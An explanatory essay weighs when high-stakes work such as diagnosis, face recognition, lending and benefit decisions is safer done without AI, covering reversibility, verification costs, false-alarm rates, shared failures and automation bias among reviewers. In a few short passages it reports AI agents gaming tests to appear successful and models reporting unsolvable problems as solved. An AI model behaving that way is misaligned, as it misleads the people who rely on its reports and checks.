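# When a High-Stakes Task Should Be Done Without AI Even Though AI Is Available

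## What is being compared when a task could be done with or without AI?

A high-stakes task is one in which an error can kill someone, damage their health, or deprive them of their liberty, livelihood or a large sum of money, or in which nobody can undo the error. Examples include reading a scan for cancer, setting the dose of a drug, freezing a bank account and stopping a suspect in a railway station. Hospitals, banks and police forces did this work for decades with trained people, written rules and simple arithmetic. Many can now hand part or all of it to an AI system, meaning software that learned its behaviour from data instead of following steps that a programmer wrote.

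The question is usually whether an organisation would do the task more safely with an AI system than without it, given that people will fail to find, stop or undo some of the system's errors. Basic capability is seldom the issue, because AI systems now outscore professionals on many tests.

### What makes the stakes high

The stakes of a task depend on how severe an error can be, whether anyone can correct it and how fast, and how many people it affects. An error in a whole hospital's dosing table, for example, is more serious than an error in one patient's dose. The stakes also depend on whether the people who bear the loss chose the risk. An investor who lets a program trade with her own savings chose it, unlike a claimant whose benefit a program stops.

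The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same list. Its *Article 7*, which applies from December 2027 to most of the uses in question, lets the European Commission add uses to the Act's catalogue of high-risk systems. The criteria, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect many people, whether those people can reasonably opt out, and how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed. In the United States, by contrast, the OMB, the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact AI". Under the definition that the law firm Wiley quotes in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a use is high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, among other things, civil rights, access to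 housing, credit or jobs, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. That definition doesn't include reversibility or consent, so it covers a loan decision even if the agency corrects a wrongful refusal the next day.

Stakes also differ from risk. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Risk levels*. A more accurate AI system lowers the risk by making harm less likely, but it doesn't lower the stakes, because a wrong dose is just as harmful when it is rare.

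Whether a step can be undone matters separately from how severe its harm could be. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital work that resists automation, draws on the value of keeping a choice open, which the economists Arrow and Fisher described in 1974 and called "quasi-option value". Suppose an irreversible step brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If waiting a week would reveal which case holds, one could act only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus any loss from the delay. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value, which would be zero if the step could be undone without loss. *Metis AI* adds that the expected-value calculations behind most AI systems will systematically underrate this value. That seems too sweeping, since a program that models the later choice would also calculate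 6. Any process, human or automatic, has this weakness if it ignores the option to decide later.

### The alternative to AI

The conventional method is the best way of doing the task without AI, and it comes in three kinds. The most familiar is trained people, such as two radiologists who read the same mammogram separately. The second is fixed-rule software, such as railway interlocking, which holds a signal at red while a train occupies the track beyond it. An engineer can point to the rule that keeps the signal red. The third is a simple formula that people can read, such as the Apgar score for newborn babies. A midwife or doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour) and adds them up.

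The alternatives to AI are not safe just because they are old. People get tired, fixed rules fail in cases nobody foresaw, and formulas leave out any factor that isn't one of their inputs. But when a rule or formula gives a wrong answer, someone can trace it to the line or number that produced it.

A conventional method can also decay. Skill loss is a decline in people's ability to do a task unaided after AI has helped with it or taken it over. Because of it, the alternative an organisation had when it bought an AI system may be gone three years later. This matters for withdrawal, an organisation's decision to pause, stop or reverse its use of an AI system it has deployed or piloted. An organisation can withdraw a system without much disruption only if it has an AI-free fallback, which is a tested way of carrying on the task with no AI system, including the people, records and authority it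 needs. Old written procedures are not a fallback if no one has tried them since the AI system arrived.

### Four arrangements, and the steps inside a task

Doing a task "with AI" can mean very different things. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' rankings of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents (systems that take actions as well as give answers) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Four arrangements are enough for deciding whether to use AI at all. The table shows how a suspicious card payment is handled under each one, and the arrangements match the five user roles only roughly.

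| Arrangement | What happens to the payment | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | An analyst, or a fixed spending limit, settles whether the bank blocks it | None |
| AI advises | The system gives a score; nothing happens until an analyst decides | Operator, collaborator |
| AI decides and a person reviews | The system blocks it; an analyst looks at the block and can lift it | Consultant, approver |
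| AI decides alone | The system blocks it; nobody looks unless the customer complains | Observer |

The two middle rows differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Under advice nothing happens, while under review the AI's decision stands. A busy analyst who skips ten cases leaves ten payments alone under advice, but leaves ten customers without their money under review.

An organisation can choose how much of a task to hand to an AI, however capable the system is. Feng and colleagues make this their main point: a very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They consider their lowest level, where the user drives the work and calls on the agent when needed, well suited to high-stakes work that takes expertise. But the AI is still involved at that level, and limiting it to advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Defining AI Agents*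 (2026) lists over-reliance as a danger from the lowest level at which AI takes part. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence, or to stop looking for errors, is usually called automation bias. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), on language models and the allocation of donor organs, warns that a model with no final say can still steer people's attention and supply the reasons they then give. A model that rarely declines to answer may also push people towards a firm choice where they would have hesitated. The paper infers this last danger from how the models behaved, so the effect is plausible but not measured.

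The choice to work without AI can also apply to a single step of a task. When British Transport Police used face recognition at London stations, the force first drew up a watchlist of people wanted by police or the courts. Software, the only AI in the process, compared passing faces with the list and raised an alert at a possible match. An officer then compared the camera image with the person and decided whether to speak to them. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) mentions a similar division of labour in medicine, where systems screen large numbers of images for possible cancers and pick out the ones that need human review.

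European law recognises such partial use. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, a system in a listed high-risk area can avoid being classified as high-risk if it performs only "a narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the decision. But a step that looks procedural can still determine the outcome for some people. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) includes a case in which risk scores set the order in which health experts telephone people who may be in danger. The experts make every call, but if they can make 50 a day and the list has 400 names, the scores determine who gets a call this week.

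### Checking an answer and undoing an action

How much harm an AI system's errors do depends on verification and control. Verification is the ability to find out whether an output is right before it does harm. Control is the ability to limit what the system can do, stop it, and undo what it did. A task can allow one without the other, though people often treat both as "oversight".

Suppose a bank's AI system prepares an instant transfer to a supplier. A clerk can check it in seconds by comparing the account number and amount with the invoice and the supplier's file. But once the money has gone to a fraudster's account, the bank may never get it back. Verification is easy but control is poor, so the clerk has to check the transfer before the bank sends it. Now suppose the system places a temporary hold on a customer's payment because it resembles fraud. The bank may not know for weeks whether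 the payment is fraudulent, but an employee can release the hold in a minute. Here verification is hard and control is good, at least if the customer can reach an employee before the payment is due.

To verify an output, one needs something to check it against. The correct answer, where one exists, is called ground truth. For the transfer, it is in the supplier's file. For the suspected fraud, it becomes known late, if at all. For the question of which patient should get a kidney, there may be no correct answer, only a rule that people have agreed on.

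Control also has parts, and Feng and colleagues separate what an agent can do from how long it runs without its user. An agent that can use only a calculator may work all night unsupervised and do little damage, while one with many tools may be tolerable because it keeps asking for permission. An organisation can restrict an agent's tools or its unsupervised running time without making the system less capable.

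### The fair comparison

A fair comparison sets the whole process with AI against the best process without it, on the same cases. The process with AI includes its reviewers, appeals from people it wronged, and system downtime. The process without AI includes fatigue, backlogs and ordinary human mistakes, but it should be well run and adequately staffed, because almost any AI system would compare well with a badly understaffed office.

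An AI system can make fewer errors than people in a test but more in use. Suppose an office handles 10,000 benefit claims a year. Its caseworkers get 400 of them wrong, and an AI system tested on the same claims gets 200 wrong. Then a software update makes the system misapply one rule, and for a fortnight it decides every claim wrongly, about 385 of them. The year's errors rise to nearly 580, more than the caseworkers would have made. This is a shared failure, in which one fault makes many decisions go wrong at once because they depend on the same system. (Caseworkers can share a fault too, if a circular misstates the rule, though there is a fair chance that one of them will remember the old one.) If the office had noticed the fault within a day, it would have affected about 40 claims, and the AI, with the same test accuracy, would still have made far fewer errors than the caseworkers.

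Published comparisons rarely measure AI against the people who would otherwise do the task. Many use an average person instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools, which any fair test needs. It also proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. That may suit a measure of general ability, but a hospital's alternative to AI is a trained professional. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and the people sampled. It cites a review that found small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and no report of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, says developers should report how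 many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the participants resemble the professionals who would do the job without AI.

Some comparisons between AI and people let the people use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI can build other AI agents, had two people attempt each task. On most tasks the AI did worse than the better of the two, but both were allowed to use an AI coding assistant. The result therefore compares AI alone with people who had AI available, and doesn't show how AI compares with people working without it. *AppSci-Bench* notes that human baselines without AI are rare in tests of agents.

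### Why a rare false alarm can still swamp the true ones

A false positive is a case that a system flags by mistake. When the thing sought is rare, most of a system's alerts can be false positives even if its test scores are good. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people, and the system detects 80% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 8 wanted people and wrongly flag about 10 others. Only 8 of the roughly 18 alerts, or 44%, would be right, so an officer who acted on every alert would stop the wrong person more often than the right one.

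In general, if p is the proportion of wanted people in the crowd, d the proportion of them that the system detects, and f the proportion of everyone else that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are correct is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). This share depends mainly on how p compares with f. With 100 wanted people in the same crowd, 89% of the system's alerts would be correct.

Real systems vary widely around the invented one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured a detection rate of 89% for one product. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist it put false alarms at about 1 in 5,700 faces, and with 1,800 photographs at 1 in 57,000. The tenfold gap is what one would expect, because a longer list gives each passer-by more chances of resembling somebody on it. The laboratory also cites police guidance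 that suggests keeping false alarms below 1 in 1,000. Applied to 100,000 faces with 10 wanted people among them, all of them on the watchlist, the figures come out like this:

| Detection rate | False alarms per other face | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 89% | 1 in 57,000 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 8.9 | 17.5 | 34% |
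| 89% | 1 in 1,000 (the guidance limit) | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |

It therefore matters which rate a police force publishes. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) counts false alerts as a share of faces scanned. It reports a rate of 0.028% for Cricklewood on 3 August, although one in six alerts that day was false. Most of the force's deployments that year had no false alerts. When almost no one on the watchlist walks past, the share of alerts that are correct can fall to zero. *Six-Month Trial of Live Facial Recognition in London Railway Stations* (McKay, 2026) reports one such case, in which the system scanned more than half a million faces and produced one alert, which was false.

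Even so, 44% might be a good result. That depends on whether an alert leads to a glance from an officer or an arrest, and on how well officers with a sheet of photographs would do in the same crowd. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software but not the officers' check of each alert. Its design would also suit a comparison of how well officers find people with and without the software. In the test, 401 people whose photographs were on the watchlist walked repeatedly past the cameras among the public, so the laboratory knew whom the software should have recognised. Some came from acting and extras agencies, and the rest were young volunteers from the Police Cadets.

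## When is the gain from AI larger than the cost of checking it?

To weigh a task with AI against the same task without it, an organisation has to put very unlike things on one scale. It may save money on every case and make fewer errors, yet take on a small chance of a fault that spoils thousands of cases at once. If it expresses all of this as money per case, it does better with AI when

(c_h − c_a − v) + [p_h − p_a(1 − d)]L > qK/N

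The left side is the gain on ordinary cases. The first bracket is the saving on handling each case, where c_h is the cost of the conventional method, c_a is the cost of using the AI, and v is the cost of checking the AI's answer. The error rates of the conventional method and the AI are p_h and p_a. The check catches a share d of the AI's errors, which leaves an error rate of p_a(1 − d), and L is the loss from an average error. On the right, q is how much using the AI instead of the conventional method raises the yearly chance of a shared failure, K is the cost of such a failure, and N is the number of cases a year.

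For example, an office might handle 10,000 cases a year. A trained person costs 50 euros per case and gets 3% of cases wrong. The AI costs 1 euro per case and gets 1% wrong. Checking its work costs 20 euros per case and catches half of its errors, and each uncaught error costs 2,000 euros. With AI, the office saves 50 − 1 − 20 = 29 euros per case on handling. Errors fall from 3% to 0.5%, which saves another 0.025 × 2,000 = 50 euros. The total gain is 79 euros per case, or 790,000 euros a year. If a shared failure would cost 20 million euros, the same as getting every case in the year wrong, using AI is worse than using the trained person once q, the yearly probability of such a failure, exceeds 790,000 / 20,000,000 = 3.95%, or about one failure in 25 years.

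| Assumptions | Saved on handling | Saved on errors | Gain per case | AI loses once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 29 | 50 | 79 | 3.95% |
| Checking costs as much as redoing the work (v = 50) | −1 | 50 | 49 | 2.45% |
| Weaker AI, weaker check (p_a = 4%, d = 10%) | 29 | −12 | 17 | 0.85% |

When v is 50, the AI saves no labour, so its accuracy is the only reason to use it. The last row is more troubling because the AI still passes on its low cost, even though the office now makes 360 errors a year where its staff made 300. The office keeps the savings, and 60 more people suffer an error each year.

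Higher stakes change this, because if L and K are 100 times larger, the handling costs hardly matter. The AI in the last row is then worse than people at any value of q, since it makes more errors even after the check. The AI in the first row is still better than people as long as q stays below about 2.5%, which is almost exactly the fall in the error rate. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to avoid AI, because they favour whichever method makes fewer errors after checking, unless a shared failure is likely enough to cancel the difference.

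The rule has several limitations. It uses one average loss for all errors, though an AI may fail on different cases than people do, and its errors may be worse. It leaves out fixed costs, such as buying the system and keeping an AI-free fallback. It treats a 4% chance of losing 20 million as equal to a certain loss of 800,000, which is reasonable for a government but reckless for a small clinic that the larger loss would bankrupt. It treats p_h as constant, though skill loss may raise it within a few years. It also has no term for a person's claim to have another person decide her case.

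### The number nobody can measure well

An office can estimate most of these quantities in a few weeks. If it runs the AI on 1,000 past cases with known answers and finds 10 errors, the AI's error rate, p_a, is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. It can roughly estimate d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, by planting errors among the AI's answers and counting how many the reviewers find.

No such test exists for q. After n years without a shared failure, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below roughly 3/n. Showing that q is under 3.95% would take about 75 years without a failure, and showing that it is under 0.85% would take about 350. The supplier will have replaced the model long before then. Watching 75 offices for one year would be quicker, but if they all use the same model, the result is closer to one year of evidence than to 75.

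K is easier to deal with because it depends on how long a fault runs. An office that can't find out q may still be able to make it matter less by noticing faults sooner. K is 20 million euros if nobody notices for a year. If the office noticed within a fortnight, a fault that made every decision wrong would spoil about 385 cases and cost about 770,000 euros. That is slightly less than the yearly gain of 790,000 euros, so the AI would still roughly break even with one such fault every year.

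### Why firms skip the check

In the first row of the table, the check costs more than it saves on ordinary cases. It costs 20 euros per case and prevents an average loss of 0.5% × 2,000 = 10 euros, so dropping it would raise the office's gain from 79 to 89 euros per case. Over a year, the check costs a net 100,000 euros. Since the possible loss is 20 million euros, the check is worth having only if it also lowers q by at least half a percentage point. It may do so, but nobody can prove it.

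Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this predicament to become more common. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) In their model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification is an expert's wage, times the delay before the outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor in a start-up may wait years to learn whether the investment was sound. The whole wait counts toward the cost, even if the checking itself takes an afternoon, because the investor is answerable for the outcome throughout. Experience shortens the delay, since experienced experts can often foresee how a case will end. But such experts are scarce, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification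 will cost more even though it takes less time.

Catalini and colleagues consider a task safe to hand over when the AI costs less than the wage it replaces and the check costs less than the organisation will pay for it. If the AI is cheap enough but the check is not, the task falls into what they call the "runaway risk zone". A firm there has every incentive to use the AI and skip the check. They call this "privately rational" because the firm keeps the gain while others bear part of the risk. As support, they note that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat replies, pictures and short bits of code, which a user can judge in seconds.

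Their model goes too far in counting unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful output. In the invented office, an unchecked AI that is wrong 1% of the time still does better than people who are wrong 3% of the time. But without the check, the office can't tell whether the AI's error rate is still 1%. The rate could rise to 4% after an update, and the office might first learn of it through a lawsuit. The prediction that the gap between doing and checking must keep widening is also as much an assumption as a finding, since it depends on people's capacity to check growing slowly.

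Catalini and colleagues warn that letting a second AI do the checking to save effort can create false confidence, because systems that learned from similar material tend to miss the same errors. If so, d can be close to zero for the errors that matter, even when the second system scores very well by itself. A model's report on its own work is even less reliable. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), models could recognise that a problem had no solution and still report it as solved.

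Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, define the cost of checking as the cost of finding out whether an output is complete, defensible and usable as well as correct. An auditor who signs a company's accounts needs evidence that will stand up in a dispute, even if the AI got every figure right. An estimate of v that counts only the time a reviewer spends reading the output will therefore be too low. They argue that an organisation will keep review and sign-off in-house when checking is expensive or when no contract can pass the responsibility to a supplier. It may still buy in a routine part of the job, such as extracting figures from documents.

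The problem is worse when a failure would hit many organisations at once. If the office would bear only 5 million of the 20 million loss, it has reason to keep using AI until q reaches 15.8%, even though the limit for everyone together is still 3.95%. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a version of this problem in which firms' AI agents can divert computing capacity to work that only looks like success, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. A loss that hits the whole economy becomes more likely as agents across all firms divert more capacity. Each firm is too small to affect that likelihood, so it takes the risk as given when it decides how much AI to install and how much verification to buy.

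Pinter finds that firms in this position don't necessarily buy too little verification. When all firms check more, useful production expands and wages rise, which reduces the return each owner expected. Firms would check slightly too much if there were no common risk, and because there is one, they could be checking too much or too little. The result is firmer for how firms divide their spending. If they all moved a little money from AI capacity to verification, useful output would not drop, the common risk would fall, and people would be better off. So the model supports the claim that firms use too much AI for the amount of checking they do, but not the broader claim that they check too little.

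To put numbers on the model, Pinter also had to ask four AI models for plausible values. Their twelve central assessments implied a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. Among 36 further scenarios they supplied, two implied chances of about 68% and 83%. These figures describe the risk to an economy, not to one office, but anyone choosing a value for q faces much the same difficulty.

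### Which answers are cheap to check

A check is easy and reliable when a correct answer exists, when it arrives soon, and when confirming it takes less work than producing it. The supplier payment in the previous section meets all these conditions because the account number is on file. A forecast of tomorrow's rain meets only some of them. Nobody can confirm it today, but comparing forecasts with the weather for a few months shows how often the forecaster is wrong. Fast feedback like this can't prevent an error in the current case, but it keeps the estimate of p_a accurate and exposes a shared failure early.

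Mathematical proof is the clearest case. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step. Finding the proof may take years, but checking it usually takes minutes or hours, and the result doesn't depend on who found the proof or how. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent examples of AI progress in mathematics involving such checking: formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

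With a checker like this, d is practically 1 and the rule no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. An AI whose attempts fail 99 times in 100 is still useful if the checker rejects all 99. People still have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they had in mind. That takes expertise, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

Ordinary software is harder to check. Tests cover only some of a program's possible inputs, so an AI agent can pass them without having done the job. Pinter's example of verification is a set of hidden tests, which are harder to pass this way. In medicine, how soon an error is found can depend on the AI's answer. If an AI marks a scan as suspicious, a biopsy shows within days whether it was right. If it marks the scan as clear, the patient goes home without a biopsy, and the hospital learns of an error only if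 a cancer turns up later.

### Predictions that hide their own errors

Checking is hardest when software predicts what a person will do and someone acts on the prediction. Suppose a lender's model turns down 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 who get a loan fail to repay. That 5% default rate looks good, but the lender can't tell from its records whether 200 of the 300 rejected applicants would have defaulted or only 40, because people who got no loan had nothing to repay.

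Errors are even harder to measure in court. If a judge detains a defendant because a score predicts another offence, the defendant has no chance to prove the score wrong. Only the opposite mistake can be seen, when someone with a low score is released and offends. An intervention can also make a correct prediction look false. If a social worker visits a family that the software picked out, and no harm follows, the visit may have prevented it or there may never have been any danger. In all these cases, part of p_a may never be known, however much effort goes into measuring it. Retraining the model on such records makes the problem worse, because they contain outcomes only for people the old model rated as low risk.

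There are partial remedies. The lender can give loans to a random sample of the people its model rejects, accepting some defaults to learn who would have repaid. A court could release some defendants whom the software would detain, but it can hardly detain people at random. Researchers can also compare strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases, and study what happens with defendants whom only the lenient judges would release.

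None of this makes people better at predicting. A judge who detains someone on instinct doesn't find out whether detention was necessary either, so p_h is just as hard to know. There is still reason to be cautious about replacing many judges with one score, because the researchers' comparison depends on disagreement between strict and lenient judges, and much of that disagreement disappears once every court follows the same score.

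### Models that people can read

When nobody can check a prediction against the outcome, people can still examine how the model produced it if the model is simple enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Companies often pair a complicated model with a second program that explains its answers. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be wholly faithful. If it matched the model in every case, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches in only 90% of cases, the reader can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them.

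Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences, many different models tend to reach nearly the same accuracy, and there is a fair chance that one of them is simple. Her example uses three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts that draws on more than 130 pieces of information. A clerk who can read the rules can also see when a wrong entry for previous offences has changed the result, which is much harder with a secret calculation that uses 130 entries.

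Suppose the worked example also includes a simple formula that costs 1 euro per case, needs no separate check and is wrong 2% of the time. The formula is then the best conventional method, so the AI should be compared with it instead of with the staff. The AI saves nothing on handling and its check costs 20 euros, while its lower error rate is worth 0.015 × 2,000 = 30 euros. The gain from AI shrinks from 79 euros to 10, and AI becomes the worse choice once q exceeds 0.5%. An organisation that compares an AI only with its staff can miss this.

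But much high-stakes work doesn't use data that fits in a table. A mammogram is millions of pixels, and no one has written three if-then rules that find a tumour in them. For images, speech and free text, large neural networks are far more accurate than any model a person can read from start to finish, so insisting on a readable model would mean missing more cancers. For images, Rudin proposes networks that justify a classification by pointing to similar parts of stored examples. Their reasoning is easier to follow, but they are still much harder to read than a few rules. A busy reviewer may also still miss the errors of a model that can be read. Rudin's argument is strong for loans, bail and benefits, but considerably weaker for scans.

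### From test scores to error rates in use

If people can't read a model, they have to get p_a from tests. One of the most striking recent tests of AI against professionals was of Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. Microsoft presented the results on 22 October 2026 in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and in the journal *Science*. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the same figures and adds that doctors without reference material got 22% of the hard cases right.

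If we treat the results as error rates, p_a is 17% and 20%, and p_h is 64% and 53%. If those rates also held in a clinic, the other terms in the rule would hardly matter.

But all the patients were simulated. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers turned 304 published cases into the step-by-step encounters used as hard cases. The doctor or the AI decided what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, and a language model with the case file revealed each finding on request. A real patient who is in pain and forgets to mention a drug is harder to question than that model. This difficulty may affect doctors and the AI equally, or it may affect the AI more, and we can't tell which from a simulation.

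The doctors' 36% is an even poorer guide to p_h. Hospitals send cases this hard to specialists or to a team, but no specialists took part in the test, as 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. The doctors' score also varies widely with the test conditions. On the 2025 version, 21 American and British generalists scored 19.9% without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In 2026, reference material alone raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%. It is unknown how much consulting a specialist would have added.

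The emergency result is the more useful of the two because its cases come from records of common American emergency visits. The gap between AI and doctors is 33 percentage points on those cases and 47 on the hard ones. These figures measure diagnoses, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish outcomes for patients. L remains unknown, because some wrong diagnoses lead to the same treatment as the right one and some kill. The scores also don't give v or d, because they are for the AI without a doctor checking its answers. Much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, so the version a hospital buys next year will have a different p_a, probably a lower one.

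The study shows that, given the same written evidence, the AI reaches the right diagnosis far more often than a generalist working alone, at an estimated half to a third of the cost. That is close to the relevant comparison for a remote clinic whose only doctor is a generalist. A university hospital with specialists on site needs a different comparison. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which could supply some of the missing numbers.

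A single test score can also hide how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% when one success was enough, but they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and all the variants.

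These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the risk is lower for an office that handles only text than for one that reads scans or photographs.

For a case that the AI decides once, the single-try score is still the right basis for p_a. Consistency matters when the work has many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time. Consistency also matters for fairness, since two claimants with the same facts may get different decisions. Inconsistent errors are easier to catch, because an office can run the AI twice and send the cases where the answers differ to a person. This raises d with little extra work, but it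 doesn't catch an error that the AI repeats every time.

Repeated runs can also reveal differences between systems that score similarly on a single run. On one set of 25 engineering problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, two OpenAI models had first-run scores too close to tell apart with confidence. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6-Sol missed nine of them at least once. A buyer who tested each model only once could easily have picked the less reliable one.

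### Who should have to prove what

An organisation can, with effort, measure p_a, p_h and d, but neither supporters nor opponents of an AI system can measure q. The decision therefore depends heavily on which side has the burden of proof.

One argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the AI is that the organisation gets the savings and holds the data, while the people harmed by errors usually have neither. Decades of use have also revealed the conventional method's faults, while the new system's are still unfamiliar. And an office that waited too long can start using the system at any time, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a faulty one. Rudin suggests a mild form of this burden for certain high-stakes decisions, under which nobody may use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

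But waiting also harms people. In the worked example, the staff make 300 errors a year and the checked AI makes 50, so each year of delay results in 250 more errors than using the AI would. If the errors are missed heart attacks, some of those patients die, and no inquiry will ever identify them. Requiring proof that q is below 3.95% would mean waiting about 75 years, which amounts to a ban. Few conventional methods had to pass such a test. Where there are no doctors, the alternative to the AI is no diagnosis, so p_h is the error rate of doing nothing.

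Each side is right about a different part of the rule. An organization that wants to use the AI should have to measure p_a and d on its own cases, against a well-run conventional method, because it can do so in weeks and nobody else can. For q, it should instead have to show that it would notice and stop a fault quickly and could repair most of the harm. Limiting the number of cases is a weaker substitute. A trial on 500 cases keeps the total loss small, but it shrinks the possible gain in the same proportion, so the limit on q stays the same. In the example, cutting the time to notice a fault from a year to two weeks strengthened the case for using the AI more than any plausible improvement in its accuracy would.

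Some organisations can't meet that condition, because the harm is immediate and permanent or because no one can find out whether the decision was right. If a defendant is detained, for example, no one learns what they would have done if released. In such cases, the burden of proof should stay with those who want to use the AI, even if that means a long wait. If an organisation can meet the condition and the measured error rates favour the AI, those who refuse to use it should have to justify their decision. A hospital that turns down such a system should at least have to publish its own error rate.

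## Can human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

Many organisations that use AI for high-stakes work rely on a person to check its output. How much that person helps depends on d, the share of the AI's errors they catch. The invented office in the previous section had a d of 50%. In experiments with doctors, d is often lower, even among those with many years of experience, and it depends heavily on how the work is arranged.

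### Why reviewers miss errors

A good AI system is hard to supervise because it is rarely wrong. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who checks 100 claims a day will get about one wrong answer a day. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she will get about one every two working weeks. People find it hard to keep looking for errors that almost never appear. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about inattentive employees missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

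The reviewer also tends to see the AI's answer before she has formed her own, and it pulls her judgment towards it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this on 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

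| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Sánchez warns against treating these figures as estimates for a real clinic, since no patient was at risk and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in use. It isn't clear which way these differences bias the result. Radiologists may take more care with real patients, but they also have more reason to be suspicious when suggestions are wrong in 30% of cases than when they are wrong in 1%.

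Experience protects reviewers from the AI's errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI.

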